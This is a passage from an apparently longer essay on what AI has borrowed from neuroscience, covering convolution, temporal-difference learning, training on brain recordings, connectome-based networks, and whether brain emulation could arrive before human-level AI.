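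Kunihiko Fukushima, an engineer at the Japanese broadcaster NHK, built this arrangement into a program called the neocognitron in 1980. It alternated layers of the two kinds. In the layers modelled on simple cells, many units apply the same pattern of weights, each to its own patch of the image:

y(i, j) = f( Σ w(a, b) × x(i + a, j + b) )

Here x is the brightness at each point, w is the shared pattern, and f is a rule that lets strong matches through. A unit in the next layer responds if any of several neighbouring units detects the pattern. These two steps are the core of a convolutional network.

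Sharing weights makes learning much easier. Suppose a layer has 100 × 100 units, each looking at a patch of 5 × 5 points. With one shared pattern, the program has 25 weights to learn. If each unit had its own pattern, there would be 250,000, and if each unit looked at a whole image of 100 × 100 points, there would be 100 million.

Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs trained such a network in 1989 with backpropagation, a method that works backwards from an error to find how each weight should change. After three days of training on a workstation, the network misread 5% of handwritten postcode digits. The breakthrough on ordinary photographs came only in 2012, with the network AlexNet. Training it on 1.2 million labelled photographs took two gaming graphics cards five to six days. They performed roughly 10¹⁸ operations, which Colossus at its 2024 peak could do in a hundredth of a second.

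Recording one cell at a time with an electrode was enough to find the principle, so imaging did not limit this borrowing. Engineers had the design 32 years before AlexNet, but not the computing power or the labelled photographs that AlexNet used. They also had to add weight sharing and backpropagation, which did not come from biology. No known mechanism keeps the synapses in distant patches of cortex identical, and neuroscientists still dispute whether the brain does anything like backpropagation. From 2020, networks without built-in convolution matched convolutional ones when they had enough images to learn from, so the borrowed principle had been most valuable when data and computing were scarce.

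### Dopamine and the algorithm that came first

Temporal-difference learning went the other way, from an algorithm to the brain. Richard Sutton published its general form in 1988, after working with Andrew Barto on models of how animals learn to expect a reward. The program keeps an estimate V of how much reward will follow each situation. After every step it calculates a prediction error, δ, and corrects the estimate by a fraction α of that error:

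δ = r + γV(next situation) − V(present situation)

V(present situation) ← V(present situation) + αδ

The reward just received is r, and γ makes later rewards count for less. The program can therefore learn from each step without waiting for the final outcome.

Suppose a light comes on at an unpredictable moment, one unit of juice follows, and γ is 1. At first V(light) is 0, so the juice produces an error of 1. After many repetitions V(light) reaches 1. The juice now produces no error, because 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. The light produces an error of 1, since it raises the expected reward from 0 to 1. If the juice doesn't come, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

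Wolfram Schultz saw the same pattern when he recorded from dopamine neurons in monkeys. At first, the neurons fired when a monkey received juice. After training, they fired at the signal that predicted the juice, and they paused if the juice did not arrive on time. Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague described the match between the neurons' activity and the algorithm in 1997, nine years after Sutton's paper. By then, Gerald Tesauro of IBM had used the algorithm to train a program that played backgammon almost as well as the best humans.

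The algorithm's biological source was the behaviour of animals in conditioning experiments, so it needed no brain imaging. Computers of the early 1990s were fast enough to make it useful. Neuroscientists needed electrodes to record the dopamine signal and the algorithm's equation to interpret it.

However, these two successes are a biased sample, because engineers could only borrow principles that studies of behaviour and recordings from single electrodes had revealed. If other useful principles are visible only in the wiring of thousands of neurons, nobody would have found them with those methods.

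### Byrnes and the case for mapping mammals

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, thinks the most important principles do not require a full map of the brain. In his 2022 series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, he divides the brain into a part that learns from scratch and a part that steers it. He estimates that the learning part, which includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum, makes up about 96% of the brain's volume. Its output is useless to the animal until it learns. The steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate reflexes and drives such as hunger, pain and an interest in other people.

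If Byrnes is right, most of an adult's connectome resembles the trained weights of an artificial network. Someone training a similar network needs the training program, not the weights. Brain-like AI would therefore require the brain's learning algorithms, their rough layout, and enough of the innate drives to make the system learn useful things. The genome has to encode all of this, so the genomic bottleneck gives the theory some support.

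An experiment on ferrets also suggests that a single learning method can handle more than one sense. Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT redirected signals from newborn ferrets' eyes into the pathway that normally leads to the auditory cortex. The auditory cortex then developed cells that responded most strongly to edges at particular orientations, although the cells were arranged in a less orderly way than in normal visual cortex.

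Zador's examples of innate skill are weaker evidence against Byrnes than they seem. A newborn colt, for example, walks using circuits in its brainstem and spinal cord, and Byrnes does not claim that those circuits learn from scratch. Evidence that the cortex inherits detailed wiring for many particular tasks would count more against him. He allows for an inherited large-scale layout, so the dispute is about how much finer detail the genome supplies and how much an AI would lose without it.

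IARPA, by contrast, funded the MICrONS map of mouse cortex in the hope that engineers could use its findings in machine learning. This should help, because nobody knows how the cortex determines which synapses to change after a mistake, and a map that identified cell types could show which fibres might carry the necessary signal. It could also rule out learning algorithms that need connections the cortex does not have.

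So far, the map has confirmed existing ideas more than it has provided new ones. For example, the wiring rule that Ding and colleagues found also emerged in artificial networks through ordinary training. A more complete map may still reveal something engineers have not thought of.

Maps may be most useful for understanding the innate drives. The hypothalamus contains many small groups of cells with different jobs, so researchers cannot expect one algorithm to explain them all. In 2023, Byrnes himself argued for more funding of connectomics, partly because connectomics could help explain human social instincts. In a related approach, *NeuroAI for AI Safety* proposes inferring the brain's reward and loss functions (the quantities that its learning increases or reduces) from behaviour, artificial networks and comparisons between species.

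### Yudkowsky's objection to brain-based dates

If AI needs only a learning algorithm, the brain's computing power may be little help in predicting when AI will arrive. Yudkowsky (2021) made this argument in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, through an invented dialogue with Hans Moravec. The fictional Moravec estimates that the brain performs 10 trillion operations per second, expects a supercomputer to reach that speed around 2010, and predicts human-level AI at about the same time.

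Yudkowsky objects to the last step. He argues that the computing power AI requires depends on how much its designers know, so the requirement falls as computer science advances, while the available computing power rises. AI arrives when the available power meets the requirement. The brain shows only how much computing power evolution needed, using methods very unlike an engineer's. It doesn't show how much engineers would need or how fast that amount is falling.

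Suppose available computing grows tenfold every five years. If the computing required stays fixed, an error of six powers of ten in estimating it moves the predicted date by 30 years. If better knowledge also cuts the requirement tenfold every five years, the same error moves the date by only 15 years. Even a forecaster who knows the brain's exact speed can't tell from it which case applies.

Carl Shulman, an AI forecaster, replied in the comments that forecasts should include computing, labour and time, but should still focus most on computing. Over the history of AI, he argued, computing had grown by many powers of ten and the number of researchers by only a few. Faster machines had also let researchers run more experiments and find algorithms that work only at large scale.

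Chess gives both sides some support. Paul Christiano, another commenter, compared the program that won the 1995 computer championship with later ones. Modern algorithms would have cut the spending on computing needed to win that year to about a fiftieth, and modern hardware would have cut it to less than a thousandth. But better software looks far more important than better hardware for reaching the 2015 standard of play, because the old algorithms hardly improve no matter how much computing they use.

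Some commenters also thought the dialogue was unfair to Moravec. In his 1988 book, he expected a $10 million supercomputer with the brain's power before 2010, but a $1,000 computer with that power only by 2030. One commenter quoted a passage from the book that put "human equivalence" 40 years away, in 2028. That date looks far more reasonable than 2010, though Yudkowsky would reply that a wide enough range can include the right answer by luck.

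Shulman's reply justifies tracking computing closely, but not treating the brain's speed as the level computing must reach. The objection is much weaker against forecasts of brain emulation, such as Sandberg's, because an emulation has to reproduce what the brain does and cannot switch to a method that needs less computing. Yudkowsky grants that copying a particular person might take detail that general intelligence does not need.

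### Training AI on recordings from brains

A newer form of borrowing uses brain data directly in training, instead of a principle drawn from the brain. In *Distilling Neural Population Geometry into Transformers and GRUs for Motor Control*, Kapitonova and Ball (2026) trained networks to move a simulated arm with two joints and six muscles. They used existing recordings from the motor cortex of three monkeys reaching for targets. The networks needed this data only during training, when they gained credit for hitting the target and for having internal activity whose overall pattern correlated with the monkey's activity during the same reach.

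Kapitonova and Ball also tried recordings of the monkeys' hand movements as the teacher, and brain recordings matched to the wrong reaches. The table gives the median squared error over 100 training runs, in square millimetres, for the 28 targets used in training. A GRU is a network that carries information from one moment to the next, and a transformer is the type of network used in most language models.

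| Network and monkey | No teacher | Hand movements | Brain recordings | Mismatched recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, monkey 1 | 58.4 | 38.6 | 33.7 | 50.8 |
| GRU, monkey 2 | 60.7 | 38.6 | 26.8 | 50.1 |
| GRU, monkey 3 | 55.6 | 46.6 | 48.4 | 59.1 |
| Transformer, monkey 1 | 24.3 | 9.8 | 12.2 | 39.4 |
| Transformer, monkey 2 | 31.4 | 15.8 | 8.6 | 28.5 |
| Transformer, monkey 3 | 28.2 | 16.8 | 15.9 | 30.1 |

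With brain recordings as the teacher, the error was 13% to 73% lower than with no teacher. In the best case, the typical error in each direction fell from about 5.6 to 2.9 millimetres. But hand movements, which a camera can record without surgery, did nearly as well. Across these and two other sets of targets, brain recordings gave the lowest error in ten of 18 comparisons and hand movements in the other eight. In pooled tests, brain recordings did better on two of the three sets. The task is simple. Both researchers work at a company, NeuroMentum AI, as well as at the University of Freiburg, so an independent repetition would be valuable.

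Speech models give a similar result. Moussa and Toneva (2025), in *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*, adjusted two pretrained models to predict functional MRI scans of three people who had each listened to about 16 hours of stories. The models became better at identifying speech sounds and types of sentence. With enough scans, they matched but did not beat models adjusted to imitate the internal activity of a language model, a method that needs no brain scans.

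When is it worth paying for brain data, then? Lewis, Schwab and Pitkow (2026), in *How Much is Brain Data Worth for Machine Learning?*, define an exchange rate between brain samples and ordinary training examples:

error(B brain samples, T examples) = error(no brain samples, T + ρB examples)

If ρ is 3, each brain sample is worth three more examples. In the mathematical model, brain data helps mainly by showing which features of the input the brain ignores, so that the learner can ignore them too. If the brain's features match the task imperfectly, this benefit is limited no matter how many recordings a laboratory collects.

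The ceiling makes brain data a poor substitute for ordinary data at large scale. Suppose a set of recordings is worth a million labelled examples. A team with a million examples of its own would need two million to do as well without the recordings, so they save half the labelling. A team with 99 million would save only 1%. Lewis and colleagues conclude that collecting brain data is worthwhile only under narrow conditions and in small amounts. In one simulated case based on functional MRI, brain data stopped being worth buying once a sample cost 20 times as much as a label from a human worker. Their model is linear, unlike brains and modern AI, so the threshold is only illustrative. But the general pattern matches the history of convolution, a borrowed principle that mattered less as data grew.

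### Building networks from a fly's wiring

Other researchers keep an animal's wiring but train new connection strengths. In *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, Cho, Kang and Kim (2026) used the map of the male fly's nervous system, which has 25.6 million connections. They trained one copy of the network to add whole numbers with sums up to 100 and another to match short English descriptions to sequences of touches, tastes and movements on a fly's legs.

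For comparison, they swapped the endpoints of the connections at random, keeping each neuron's number of inputs and outputs the same. The fly's wiring scored 92.8% on unseen additions, compared with 67.9% for the rewired networks. On the language test, it scored 61.6% compared with their 44.2%, where guessing would give 16.7%. A densely connected network with about the same number of adjustable strengths scored 8.7%, but it had only 5,058 units, so this is not a fair test of dense networks in general.

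The fly's wiring therefore worked better than random wiring, but the experiment does not show which feature of it helped. About 30% of the fly's connections are matched by one running the opposite way, and rewiring cut this to 0.5%. Perhaps any network with many two-way connections would do as well, in which case engineers would need only that principle, not a scan. The results also varied between training runs, and the worst run with the fly's wiring scored 78.8% on addition problems of a kind that ordinary AI already solves reliably.

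The apparent advantage of brain-like wiring can disappear when the comparison changes. Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, tested the model of fly motion vision that Lappalainen and colleagues had built. After five training steps, the network with the fly's wiring had an error of 0.514, against 0.698 for a random network. But both had started from settings learned on the fly's wiring, which favoured the fly network. When both started from the same fresh settings, the random network's error was lower by 0.002. The fly network's advantage of lower activity also disappeared when it was compared with a rewired network that kept each neuron's number of connections. Dhiman stopped training after ten steps, so a benefit could still appear later.

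Results from other teams don't settle the question. *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026) reports that the fly's wiring performed visual tasks better than the randomised networks with similarly economical wiring. *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison* (2026) tests whether real wiring is a better starting point for simulated evolution than random wiring, and reports that the answer depended on how the boundary between sensory and motor neurons was treated in the random networks. None of these experiments makes the comparison an engineer would care about, between a fly-based network and the best conventional AI of the same cost.

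### AI that did not wait for the brain

By late 2026, AI systems could write large programs, do some research-level mathematics and work for hours with little supervision. Companies built these systems by training large networks on text, code and the results of trial and error. The networks have distant roots in neuroscience, and their training uses ideas related to temporal-difference learning, but no one had scanned or grown a brain to make them. People still disagreed about whether any system had reached general human-level intelligence.

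Some researchers think AI can still borrow important principles from the brain. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), a report on an August 2025 workshop, points out that a language model learns during a long and expensive training run and then stops changing its weights. People keep learning, and sleep helps them store new memories without damaging old ones. The report also calls for AI that uses far less power, and suggests that general intelligence may require a body. The arguments for continual learning and low power rest on clear differences between brains and machines. The argument for a body is weaker, because the fact that humans and animals have bodies does not show that every intelligence needs one.

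The more serious challenge for brain emulation is that it may arrive too late. The 2026 forum memo that compares a brain scan to learned weights argues this in detail. It predicts that human-level AI will arrive within 20 years, probably within five to ten, and that a human emulation will take longer at present funding. Even after human-level AI arrives, the memo estimates, an emulation would take at least six months and quite possibly more than a year.

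He also thinks emulations would be expensive. He estimates that one running at roughly human speed would need about 20,000 H100 chips, mostly for memory. At $2 per chip per hour, it would cost $40,000 an hour. The same chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, so emulations could not compete with these models for ordinary mental work.

The conclusion depends heavily on the date for human-level AI, which the memo gives as an expectation without deriving it. If human-level AI took until 2060, emulation could come first. The cost estimates are also rough, and an AI model wrote most of the appendices that support them. Someone who wanted to preserve a particular person would care less about cost. Even so, human-level AI seems likely to arrive before emulation, as the memo concludes. Conventional AI is already useful and attracts hundreds of billions of dollars, whereas the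 memo puts spending on emulation in the low tens of millions a year.

The objection that neuroscience will arrive too late is weaker when it is used as a source of ideas than when the goal is to emulate a brain. The memo acknowledges that research on how the brain forms rewards and values could be useful long before anyone finishes an emulation. That research would still have to reach AI developers in time to affect their designs.

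### What advanced AI could speed up

If human-level AI comes first, it could remove some of the limits on copying a brain. Tracing neurons and proofreading the tracings are already largely computing problems. AI could also fit models to recordings, choose more informative experiments and find ways to simulate molecules with less computing. More computing would let more copies of the AI work on these tasks at once.

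Tissue preparation is different because chemicals take time to soak in, gels to set and stains to bind. For a human brain divided into 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre, the forum memo estimates four to five days of processing per block, most of it waiting. A laboratory can process thousands of blocks in parallel, but that doesn't shorten the time each block takes.

The memo estimates that scanning a human brain in one year would also require about 16,000 microscopes, while manufacturers currently produce a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year. AI could help design and run new factories, but people or robots would still have to build them. The estimate assumes that a microscope with the speed of ExA-SPIM can achieve the resolution of LICONN, which nobody has yet demonstrated.

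Experiments on living cells and animals may be the hardest part to speed up. Neurons grown from stem cells take one to three months to mature. An emulation that can learn needs rules for how synapses change over hours, days and weeks, and observing a week-long change takes a week. Mapping a synapse destroys it, so each sample shows it at only one moment. Simulating the chemistry instead currently costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much per measurement, by the memo's estimate, and researchers would still have to check the simulation against real cells.

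If AI speeds up only some steps of a project, the other steps come to take up most of the time. Suppose an emulation project would take 20 years, with 12 years of analysis and eight of laboratory work, one after the other. If AI made the analysis 100 times faster, the project would still take 8.1 years. Making the analysis a million times faster would save only about six more weeks.

The memo's six-month minimum therefore requires almost everything in the laboratory to work the first time. If a team scanned a human brain and then found that it had failed to label an important protein, it could not scan the same brain again. The team would want to test the whole process on mice first, probably more than once, and each test would involve living animals, chemistry and a new scan. Engineers who borrow only a principle avoid these delays because they can test it entirely in software. Advanced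 AI would therefore probably speed up this loosest way of copying the brain much more than it would speed up emulation.
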